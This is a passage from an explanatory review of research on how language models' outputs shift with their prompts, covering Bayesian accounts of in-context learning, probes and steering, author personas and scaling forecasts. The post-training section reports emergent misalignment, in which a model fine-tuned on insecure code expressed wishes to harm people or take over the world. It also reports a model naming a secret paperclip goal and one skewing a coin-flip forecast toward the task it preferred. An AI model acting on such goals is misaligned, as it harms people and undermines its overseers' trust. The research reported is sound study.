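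A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the text was. A prompt that makes every essay only slightly better can win every comparison. The appeal for effort made essays an average of 17 words longer and incident reports 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. Some of the improvement may reflect the judges' preference for length, although they also preferred the stronger prompt's translations, which scored higher for fluency.

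Other additions to the prompt had less intuitive effects. Zhou and Ackerman told the models that a sponsor would fund some cause if their text won a competition. When the model had ranked the cause highly in earlier choices, its text won 51.2% of comparisons against text written for a low-ranked cause, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the cause was harmful, the text won only 40.5% of comparisons against text written with no cause mentioned, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The writing task was the same in each case, so a detail irrelevant to the task can lower the quality of the result.

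None of this is direct evidence about base models. Post-training rewards a model for treating "You are a world-class essayist" as an instruction to write well. A base model would treat it as part of a document, and on the web such a phrase might be more common in advertising than before excellent essays. It is an open question whether the phrase would improve a base model's writing, and the answer could differ between corpora.

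### Which cues are reliable

The most reliable effects come from the text that the model has to continue, rather than from remarks about that text's quality. Toxic openings increased toxicity in every base model that Gehman and colleagues tested, and a bug in the opening lowered the success rate of all four models that Dinh and colleagues tested, on both sets of problems. One can predict the direction of these effects with some confidence, even for an untested model. Their size is harder to predict because it depends on the classifier, how hard the bug is to work around, and any post-training.

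Examples in the prompt usually help a model but can mislead it even when they are all correct. In one task from McKenzie and colleagues' contest, the prompt contained several bets, each labelled by whether it had been worth making. The good bets all happened to win and the bad ones to lose, so a model could not tell from the prompt whether to judge a bet by its odds or by its result. The final question described a bet whose result did not match its odds, and larger models more often judged it by the result.

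Claims of skill, corrected spelling and changes of layout are much less dependable. Their average effect may be positive, as it was for "world-class", but for one model on one task it could range from a clear gain to none. Testing these cues on a sample of prompts is usually quicker and safer than predicting their effect from theory.

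## Measurements of how behaviour shifts as a prompt grows

If each example in a prompt adds evidence about the source, a model's behaviour should change slowly at first, quickly around even odds, and then slowly again. Researchers have tested this by adding examples to a prompt, and their results seem to conflict. Smooth curves fit the average behaviour of several models very well, but language models fail direct tests of Bayesian inference.

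### An S-shaped curve

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked chat models whether certain statements were something they would say. For a trait such as interest in science, "Yes" fitted the trait for half of the 1,000 statements and "No" for the other half, so a model couldn't match the trait by always agreeing. Before the final question, the prompt contained between 0 and 128 other questions from the same set, each with the answer that fitted the trait. The researchers recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for the final question and averaged them over 100 random prompts of each length.

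They describe the averages with a formula for the log odds that the model gives the answer that fits the trait:

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log odds without any examples, and γ sets how much evidence the examples provide. If every example counted equally, α would be zero. The researchers allow a higher α because earlier studies found that a model's loss on the Nth example falls roughly as A/N^α, where A is a constant. The sum of these losses over N examples is about A/(1−α) × N^(1−α), and they assume that the evidence grows the same way.

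Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence equals the square root of the number of examples. The table compares a model's interest in science, which starts at log odds of 1, with a trait the model rarely shows, which starts at −4. These starting values are invented.

| Examples | Evidence (nats) | Interest in science | Rare trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 5% |
| 4 | 2 | 95% | 12% |
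| 9 | 3 | 98% | 27% |
| 16 | 4 | 99% | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | over 99% | 73% |
| 64 | 8 | over 99% | 98% |

Only the rare trait follows the full S-shaped curve. Interest in science starts above the midpoint, so its curve only flattens out. Later examples also add less than earlier ones, which stretches the top of the S. If each example added a quarter of a nat, the rare trait would still reach 50% after 16 examples, but it would reach 98% after 32 instead of 64.

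Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to five traits that models rarely show, such as believing that life has no meaning. On data they had not used for fitting, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It was also 0.98 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though that model needed only a few examples to match a trait. For traits that the models show more readily, including interest in science and in music, the correlation was 0.87.

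### What the fit predicts about a new trait

The figure of 0.98 measures how well the formula predicts behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit, not how well it predicts a new trait. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a network's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, and in the formula it shifts the starting value b. Bigelow and colleagues used 33 strengths, some only 0.1 apart. They had already fitted the formula to the same trait and prompt lengths, often at very similar strengths.

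The curve for a new trait should have roughly the same shape, but we can't know in advance where it will rise. The starting value is easy to measure by asking questions without examples. Finding γ and α requires testing prompts of several lengths, and small errors in either can noticeably change the predicted number of examples. The rare trait in the table reaches even odds after 16 examples, but would need 25 if γ were 0.8 instead of 1.

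Llama needed more examples to match narcissism than to match the other four traits in the main experiment. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task in which the model labelled financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, with the meanings of the labels swapped. The formula still fitted well, with a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed many more examples than it did for the traits.

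A high correlation also doesn't rule out systematic error, since it would be the same if every prediction were ten percentage points too high. The researchers note that the formula fits averages better than the raw data, so it is a poor guide to any single prompt. All the models had been through post-training and were given the examples as chat exchanges. A base model might start from different odds, and the experiment can't show how its curve would compare.

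### A test with self-generated data

Suppose a model is given the results of 50 coin flips and assigns heads a probability of 30% on the next flip. It then generates 20 more flips itself and predicts the one after those. In any single run, the generated flips may move the prediction up or down, but the average prediction over many runs should still be 30%, because the model has received no new information about the coin.

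Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, write it as

P(next result = z | data) = P(result k steps later = z | data)

for every outcome z and every k. A Bayesian must satisfy it whenever the order of the data carries no information, as with flips of the same coin. If a model fails the test, its predictions are not those of any Bayesian who regards the order as irrelevant.

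Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data. They had each model continue the data many times and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian program. They checked whether the average result drifted as a continuation got longer, and whether results within a continuation were related in the way Bayesian inference requires.

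The models did best on coin flips. After 50 flips, most models stayed within the expected range when generating 25 more, although GPT-4 did not for some coins. The models violated the property more often when generating 100 more. The second experiment used numbers scattered around a fixed mean. After 100 numbers with a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property within the next 50, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian program in other settings.

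The third experiment used patient records written as text. Half of the patients had a symptom, and a disease affected 70% of patients with the symptom and 30% of those without it. After 80 records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the test.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about a fair coin fell as the prompt included more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, it fell more slowly than a Bayesian's would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained only a few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. On coin flips, the larger GPT-3 also passed the martingale test more often than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the researchers suggest that instruction training may explain the difference.

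Long continuations are a harsh test because occasional lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each flip, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers, so rare lapses are unlikely to explain the violations on numbers and patient records.

But passing the test also requires that the order of the examples not matter, which the mixture formula does not require. On the web, a list of coin flips might come from a textbook, a computer program or someone inventing results. People who invent results tend to avoid long runs of heads, so the order of their flips matters. A perfect model of the web would give some weight to this last source, and could therefore fail the test while following Bayes' rule exactly. The experiments rule out the idea that a model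 treats the examples in a prompt as independent draws from one unknown source, but they leave open Bayesian inference over a more realistic set of documents.

### How a good fit and a failed test can coexist

Averaging over prompts can hide departures from Bayesian behaviour. If a set of 16 examples gives the trait a probability of 30% in some orders and 70% in others, the average of 50% may lie exactly on the S-shaped curve. But a Bayesian who considered the order irrelevant would give the same probability every time. Bigelow and colleagues averaged over 100 random prompts, so their fit provides little evidence about whether order matters.

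The S shape is not strong evidence of Bayesian inference either. Language models convert internal scores into probabilities with an exponential formula, so any score that rises steadily with the number of examples produces an S-shaped curve, whether or not the score measures evidence. Improvement with longer prompts is also weak evidence. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's squared error into the model's distance from the ideal Bayesian prediction and the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. That uncertainty shrinks as the prompt grows, so a model can become more accurate without getting closer to the ideal prediction.

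A model may also fail a test of Bayesian behaviour and still predict almost as well as an exactly Bayesian one. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much loss this adds. After 256 coin flips, the extra loss was 0.020 bits per flip for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version, once the researchers had blended each model's predictions with a 1% share of 50-50 guessing to limit extreme errors. Predicting heads with a probability of 58% when the right figure is 50% would add about 0.020 bits. An error of that size barely affects the average loss, but it matters to anyone trying to forecast the probability itself.

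Chlon and colleagues traced much of the order effect to positional encoding, the signal that marks each token's position in the text. Small networks that they trained without it gave nearly identical predictions for every order of the flips, unlike networks with it. Networks still need this signal for ordinary text, where word order matters.

The practical effect of the order of material in a prompt varies, so a forecaster can ignore it in some cases but should check it in others. On 1,200 academic questions from MMLU, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave to the right answer varied across orders of the examples with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. When the prompt contained passages of evidence instead, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over different orders reduced its loss by 0.10 nats per token, compared with only 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B.

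Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 hidden Markov models, the kind of process that Xie and colleagues used in their theory. The models' accuracy approached the best possible, that of a program given the exact process, if the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden state did not persist for too long. When the sequences were more random or the state changed slowly, the models needed much longer prompts or did not reach that accuracy within 2,048 observations.

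*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that larger and more capable models changed their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given evidence in the prompt.

Written reasoning makes a large difference when a model has to state its probabilities. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) described to models an invented world with eight classes of protein and gave them all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule. The models chose experiments, saw the results and reported how likely each class was. Without written reasoning, every model's final probability for the correct class was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian player. With written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player. This task is closer to a statistics exercise than to continuing a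 web page, so success at it doesn't show that a model uses Bayes' rule when it picks up the style of a prompt.

### Networks that stop following their training tasks

Even when a network behaves like a Bayesian, its starting assumptions may not match its training data. Suppose a network has trained only on flips from two coins, one that lands heads 30% of the time and another that lands heads 70%. It then sees 90 heads in 100 flips. A Bayesian who knows that only those two coins exist will predict heads with a probability of 70%, while one who thinks any coin is possible will say about 89%.

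*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how the number of different training tasks affects the way small transformers learn from examples in a prompt. Each task had eight hidden weights, which the network had to use to calculate an output from eight inputs. The prompt gave up to 16 examples with some random error. The researchers compared the network with two ideal predictors. One assumes that only the training tasks exist, and the other, ridge regression, allows for any set of weights.

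With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's predictions closely matched those of the predictor limited to those tasks, and it did badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions began to diverge from that predictor's and improved on new tasks. Up to a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task made the network more like the limited predictor. Above that threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the limited predictor would have had a lower training loss.

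Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it doesn't follow from the distribution of training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) reply in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that it is Bayesian under a different prior. They describe a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The limited predictor fits the training data better but is more complex because it has to store every task. Early in training, a preference for simplicity favours the general predictor. As training continues, evidence for the limited predictor builds up, and it can eventually receive most of the weight.

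Wurgaft and colleagues used this account to predict networks' outputs at many stages of training, fitting three parameters for each of three artificial settings. In the regression setting, the predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance. The account also implies that the takeover comes disproportionately later as the number of tasks grows, and the experiments mostly confirmed this.

The two groups disagree about what happens with a very large number of tasks. In an experiment with coloured balls drawn from urns, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks kept drifting slowly towards the limited predictor. Raventós and colleagues saw no drift in regression, even when they trained a small network four times as long. Both results could be right if the limited predictor takes over only after more training than Raventós and colleagues used.

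The disagreement bears on whether a base model could continue a prompt in a style that no training document had. The thresholds from these experiments can't settle that question, because nobody knows how many "tasks" web text contains. Raventós and colleagues say it is unclear how to sort a language corpus into tasks at all.

### Whether two prompt changes add up

If two parts of a prompt provide independent evidence, their effects on the log odds should add up. Bigelow and colleagues' formula makes a similar assumption about examples and steering. In *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested 552 public models to see whether the effects of two prompt changes add up in this way. One change added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the prompt, and the other repeated the whole prompt. They measured how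 each change, and both together, affected the log probability that a model gave to a fixed set of responses.

Across the 552 models, the correlation between the sum of the separate effects and the effect of both changes together was 0.987 for the average log probability. The researchers also ran five question-answering tests on 485 of the models with each version of the prompts. For changes in test scores, the correlation ranged from 0.837 on TruthfulQA to 0.923 on ARC-Easy.

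These correlations show that models with larger separate effects also tend to have a larger combined effect. The correlations would be just as high if the combined effect were always half the sum of the separate effects. Oyama and colleagues also report a median prediction error of 6% for the individual responses. But they divide the error by a quantity that includes how far the model is from the average model, so the error as a share of the prompt's own effect could be larger.

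Additivity is also weak evidence for Bayesian inference because, as Oyama and colleagues point out, effects would add up in any system that responds roughly linearly to prompt changes. A repeated question also contains no new information about its answer, though it might be a sign of an unusual kind of document. Oyama and colleagues tested only one pair of changes, mainly with instructions and responses, so other pairs may interact more strongly.

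The result is still useful for estimating the joint effect of two changes that have been measured separately. It is less useful for using log probabilities to predict how a change will affect test scores. When Oyama and colleagues tried this for models left out of the fit, the correlations between predicted and actual score changes ranged from 0.25 to 0.73.

Adding effects in percentage points can also give badly wrong estimates near the steep part of an S-shaped curve. For example, the rare trait in the table starts at 2%, and a change that adds 2 nats of evidence raises it to 12%, a gain of 10 points. For two such changes together, adding the gains in percentage points gives about 22%, while adding the effects in log odds gives 50%.

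## Evidence that models represent authors and sources

The experiments so far show how a model's output changes with its prompt, but many processes inside the network could produce the same changes. One popular explanation is that the network estimates who wrote the prompt and continues as that person would. Researchers have tested parts of this idea by looking for authors' traits in a network's internal activity, and by altering that activity to see whether the output changes to match.

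### From sources to authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that this representation then influences what the model writes. Suppose a prompt refers to the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the corpus probably has no passage arguing for it that the model could imitate, and a good continuation depends on predicting what else a believer would think.

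*Simulators*, an essay by Janus from the same year, describes GPT models as simulators that can produce both agents and non-agents. The blog Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with older ideas of advanced AI as an agent pursuing its own goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. In Janus's view, GPT is none of these, but a prompt can make it produce text by a character who pursues goals.

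Both accounts are compatible with the mixture formula, in which a prompt shifts weight between sources. They add the possibility that a model combines traits into an author who never appeared in the corpus. If z stands for a combination of traits, such as profession, politics and carelessness, the formula becomes

p(y | c) = Σ_z p(z | c) p(y | c, z)

Twenty traits with two values each give about a million combinations. A corpus might include careless Python programmers and careful Fortran programmers, but no careless Fortran programmers. A list of the corpus's sources can't be used to predict how a model would write as a careless Fortran programmer, but someone who thinks in terms of traits would expect Fortran code with a careless programmer's mistakes.

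One can invent a suitable author for any output after seeing it, just as one can invent a suitable source. Measurements inside networks help because they show which distinctions a network makes, whatever those distinctions are called.

### Probes and interventions

At each token, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, for instance that the writer is an expert. Researchers choose the weights that work best on texts by known authors, then test the probe on other texts. Bürger and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), this probe worked best on the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B.

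A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers can intervene, often by steering, which replaces the activations x with

x′ = x + αv

Here v is a list of numbers, sometimes taken from the probe's weights, that represents the trait, and α sets the strength of the change. If adding "expert" activity makes the output more expert while the prompt stays the same, that activity affects the output.

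Andreas demonstrated both steps with an invented encyclopedia. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type C authors believed both, even where they conflicted. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles, each with ten statements by a single author. A probe identified the type of author from the activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. If each token is one statement, and the two sets are equally large with no overlap, this is about as good as possible, because one in 16 type C authors will by chance begin with five statements from the same set and look like type A or B. When Andreas started the network with the average activations for type A, 89% of its output was typical of type A.

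Andreas also describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews in 2017. One neuron's activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

Chess players have ratings, so their games can be used to test whether a network represents an author's ability. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. A probe on the larger network, which had 50 million parameters, distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random parameters. Even a random network passes on information about the moves that a probe can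 learn from, so only the difference between the two figures is evidence of what the network learned.

Karvonen then made a "skill vector", for example by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The table shows how often the larger network beat the chess program Stockfish on its lowest setting.

| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
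|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the win rate in the second row may be low because twenty random moves look like the play of beginners, so a good model should predict more bad moves. Adding the skill vector more than doubled that rate, so the network could play much better than it had. A model's performance after a poor prompt is therefore an unreliable guide to its ability.

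The "player skill" vector might represent an estimate of the player's rating, the quality of recent moves, or a general preference for good moves, and the experiment doesn't establish which. The distinction matters little in chess but more in text, where a writer may have an expert's tone without an expert's knowledge.

### Traits of ordinary writers

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) measures personal traits more directly. It estimates the ages of 300 writers from a model's internal state with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. However, the writers were synthetic, and their writing may fit stereotypes better than real people's does. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged a writer's age in a case that went against stereotype. If a model estimates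 writers' traits from what is typical in its corpus, it should make predictable mistakes about unusual writers.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models with 1.5 billion parameters represent authorship. Probes on the later layers always identified which of 13 writers had written a *Guardian* article from at most its first 100 tokens. The task was fairly easy, since journalists often have their own subjects as well as their own styles. In an intermediate layer, models trained with web addresses or other detailed labels represented authorship, topic and quality more clearly than an ordinary model did. But the probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, so they could extract information that the model may not use, and the researchers did not intervene on the model to check whether it does.

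Activations can also be used to tell whether a machine wrote a text. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), linear classifiers separated models' own news summaries from human ones, even though the summaries were only one or two sentences long. The classifiers performed better than a test based on perplexity.

### Is there a truthful persona?

No author is right about everything, so a model cannot learn to be truthful by imitating one person. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful writers share features, such as a formal style, that let a model group them into a single persona. A persona is a character or kind of author whose way of writing the model reproduces.

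They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using the TruthfulQA questions. A linear probe applied to the question alone predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy. But about 61% of Alpaca's answers were untruthful, so always predicting an untruthful answer would have been right nearly as often. They also think the probe may have detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

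They then trained Alpaca further on either true or false answers to 80% of the questions, and judged its answers to the remaining questions by hand. They also tested it on a separate set of misconceptions.

| Further training | Truthful on TruthfulQA | Truthful on other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |

An automatic judge found a larger improvement on TruthfulQA, from 39% to 74%. The test questions had no facts in common with the training questions, so the model must have learned something more general than the answers. It could be a truthful persona or a habit of contradicting the question, since Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. Learning to answer falsely carried over more clearly to the other misconceptions, where the fall to 31% after training on false answers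 is outside the margin of error, while the rise from 54% to 59% after training on true answers is well within it.

Joshi and colleagues' experiment with an artificial corpus is better evidence that a network can recombine traits. Each equation in the corpus started with a symbol for its author. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, and some authors nearly always used the true meanings while others nearly always used the false ones. The researchers left out all equations in which certain authors used the fourth operator. The network still predicted true answers for those authors if they had been truthful on the other three operators, and false answers if they had been untruthful. This pattern disappeared in a second corpus, where no group of authors was consistently truthful. Recombination therefore depended on which traits went together in the training data.

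Probes found both the true and the false answer in this network's last layer before it produced either, so a wrong answer was not evidence that the network lacked the right one. But the network had only four layers and received the author's identity as a symbol, while a model trained on web text has to infer it.

In larger models, truthfulness may not be a single trait. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which probes for truthfulness worked across similar tasks, such as different kinds of factual recall, but failed across very different ones. A prompt that makes a model more truthful about history might therefore have little effect on its legal reasoning.

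### Reliable and unreliable sources

A network may also learn more from sources that have proved reliable. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter base model on statements that linked invented names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers about the same names elsewhere in the data, while those with the second tag contradicted them. The model was then trained on new statements, some with each tag, without accompanying questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the names in these new statements more accurately when the statements had carried the first tag.

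The effect was small but persisted over 20 repetitions. When the model answered a question, linear probes could not detect which tag had introduced the name. The tag therefore seems to have affected how much the model learned from each new statement, and the model was probably not recalling the source and assessing its reliability when it answered. The mixture formula does not account for this, or for the effect of timing in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The data was artificial, so it is unclear how far web addresses or writing styles have the same effect in ordinary pretraining.

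More recently, *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on real news outlets. Liao and Cao showed it pictures of the same articles under different newspaper names and asked whether the source was credible. The log odds of "yes" against "no" ranged from 6.3 for *The New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*, which correspond to probabilities of 99.8% and 1%. The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with outside ratings, although with so few outlets the true correlation could be as low as 0.26.

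A simple probe for reputable outlets was perfectly accurate at every layer, even the first, because it could detect the outlets' names. Liao and Cao learned more by taking the model's activations for an article under one newspaper's name and copying them into its processing of the same article under another's. This had almost no effect in the first 60% of the network, then began to change the model's judgement at layer 19. They also intervened on the activity they had located, which reduced by 41% the model's tendency to give a reputable name more weight than warning signs in the article.

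A model that recognises a reliable source may not rely on it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models changed their answers after the prompt attributed a claim to a source. In a check on two models, the size of the change did not correlate significantly with the source's reliability, even when the prompt said that the model had searched the web and verified the attribution. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source from failing to act on a correct judgement. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a model will adopt a claim because the prompt attributes it to an outlet the model rates highly.

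### What lasts after post-training

Most people use models that have been through post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that the personas learned in pretraining survive post-training. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The network then writes the Assistant's side of the conversation. On this view, the way to predict how training on an answer will change a chatbot is to ask what sort of character would have given that answer.

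Marks and colleagues' best-known example is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to respond to simple programming requests with insecure code, and it then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into another person's program is more likely to be malicious. When other researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code explicitly, training on the same code no longer caused harmful behaviour in unrelated conversations. In another case, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was the number in the late 1870s and 1880s.

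Marks and colleagues also point to chatbots that refer to "our ancestors" as if the chatbots were human. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model gave its goal as making paperclips, a standard goal of dangerous AIs in stories. They consider it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. The example shows that the model draws on such stories, but because they had supplied the idea of a secret goal, it doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted.

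The internal evidence comes mostly from features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from a network and try to interpret. Marks and colleagues report that features from base models usually carry over to their post-trained versions. Wang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested "Okay", found a feature in GPT-4o that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Changing its activity strengthened or suppressed emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as sycophancy, and both prompts and further training could shift a model along them. This fits the curves that Bigelow and colleagues used to combine the effects of examples and steering. Lu and colleagues (2025) found an "Assistant axis" that already exists in base models and seems to represent helpful, professional human characters there.

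These studies measured shared activity and the effects of changing it. One could describe the results as post-training selecting a persona, or as post-training adjusting many separate features for tone, honesty and knowledge. The two descriptions lead to different predictions if traits tend to occur together. A model that could recombine traits freely might learn to be an honest, friendly assistant that writes insecure code. Emergent misalignment suggests that changing one trait can also change others that accompany it in the corpus, so a forecaster needs to know which traits those are.

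Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will find more of the inherited features and overestimate how much post-training preserves.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that persona explanations are too easy to produce after the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if emergent misalignment had not occurred, one could have said that the model had correctly inferred a careless author. The prediction depends on how much more often malicious programmers leave a particular kind of security hole than careless ones do, and the persona explanation does not supply that ratio. Suppose careless programmers outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, but a malicious one is ten times as likely to leave the hole. One example still leaves odds of 100 to 1 against malice, while four independent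 examples by the same author make malice ten times as likely as carelessness. If careless programmers leave such holes just as often, no number of examples will favour malice.

The bird names are harder to explain away, since it would be odd to argue that they point to a modern author. The experiment with explicit requests for insecure code is also evidence, because it changed what the code implied about its author without changing the code. Even so, these are explanations of known results. Predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence, and researchers might get them by using the base model to estimate which traits go together.

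Marks and colleagues also cite Tice and colleagues' experiment, which trained models on examples of good or bad AI behaviour. The result for good examples fits Marks and colleagues' account well, but a simple version of that account would not predict that the model trained on bad examples also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training.

Chatbots also make mistakes people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that an author can write a false line for a character out of ignorance, and that a network may likewise be unable to portray a competent Assistant. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. Without an independent measure of what the network can do, one can attribute any unhuman behaviour to a lack of ability.

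Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Outside the chat format, post-trained models often behave like base models. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued them as part of a computer notebook file. But in another test, the prompt was an unfinished message from a user who said they would set a harmless probability problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help with mass poisoning if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 versions of the test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it usually preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%.

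The coin was in the user's message, where the Assistant's preferences should have had no influence. Perhaps the network had also given the Assistant's traits to the other characters, or had learned to predict outcomes that the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues also consider that the network may have preferences of its own, outside any persona, and they do not think there is enough evidence to choose between these explanations. They expect that much more post-training could make models less like their pretrained versions, although they had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

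## Forecasts from training loss and for single prompts

By 2022, developers could forecast a language model's average loss before training it, but not what the model would be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues call this combination paradoxical. Loss on held-out text falls as a power law with increases in model size, training data and computing power. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a developer can train several small models and extend the line through their results to predict the loss of a larger one. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 11%. Measured losses stayed close to such lines over several orders of magnitude.

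### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Performance on arithmetic was much less regular. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version managed 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Gopher, a family of models from DeepMind, showed a similar jump on the academic questions of MMLU. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. All of these were base models.

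Part of the jump in addition accuracy may come from the scoring. Suppose each answer has three digits, the model's errors on those digits are independent, and an answer is marked correct only if all three are right.

| Accuracy on each digit | Accuracy on the whole sum |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 43% | 8% |
| 93% | 80% |

The left column rises fairly steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A forecaster who tracked single digits would have had some warning, but only if they had known in advance that addition was worth tracking. A model has more potential uses than anyone can list.

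Ganguli and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a task they think no language model should perform. They gave models of increasing size short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the description included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and nobody would have noticed the ability without trying the prompt.

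In the same paper, by contrast, the toxicity of the models' output rose smoothly with size, so one could have forecast it from smaller models, though not by assuming that a lower loss means better text. A model that predicts web text more accurately also reproduces more faithfully the abuse in it, as with the superstitions in TruthfulQA.

### Errors that the average hides

Average loss can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour on a rare kind of prompt. If a source supplies 0.1% of the tokens, and the model's extra loss on that source is 5 nats per token, the source adds only 0.005 nats to the average. But on that source the model typically gives the actual next token about 1/148 of the probability it should have, so its continuations would be nearly useless as imitations of the source.

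The average loss can even fall while loss on such a source rises. If loss falls by 0.015 nats on the other 99.9% of tokens and rises by 5 nats on the rare source, the average still falls by about 0.01. One in 2,000 documents in Dolma is extremist, so an error of 5 nats per token on those documents would add only 0.0025 nats to the average, assuming that they are of average length.

Measuring loss separately on each kind of text can reveal a source that the model predicts badly throughout, but the average within a source can still hide errors. A model could predict legal contracts well on average and still get the most important clause wrong, because most of a contract is routine wording.

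### From loss to test scores

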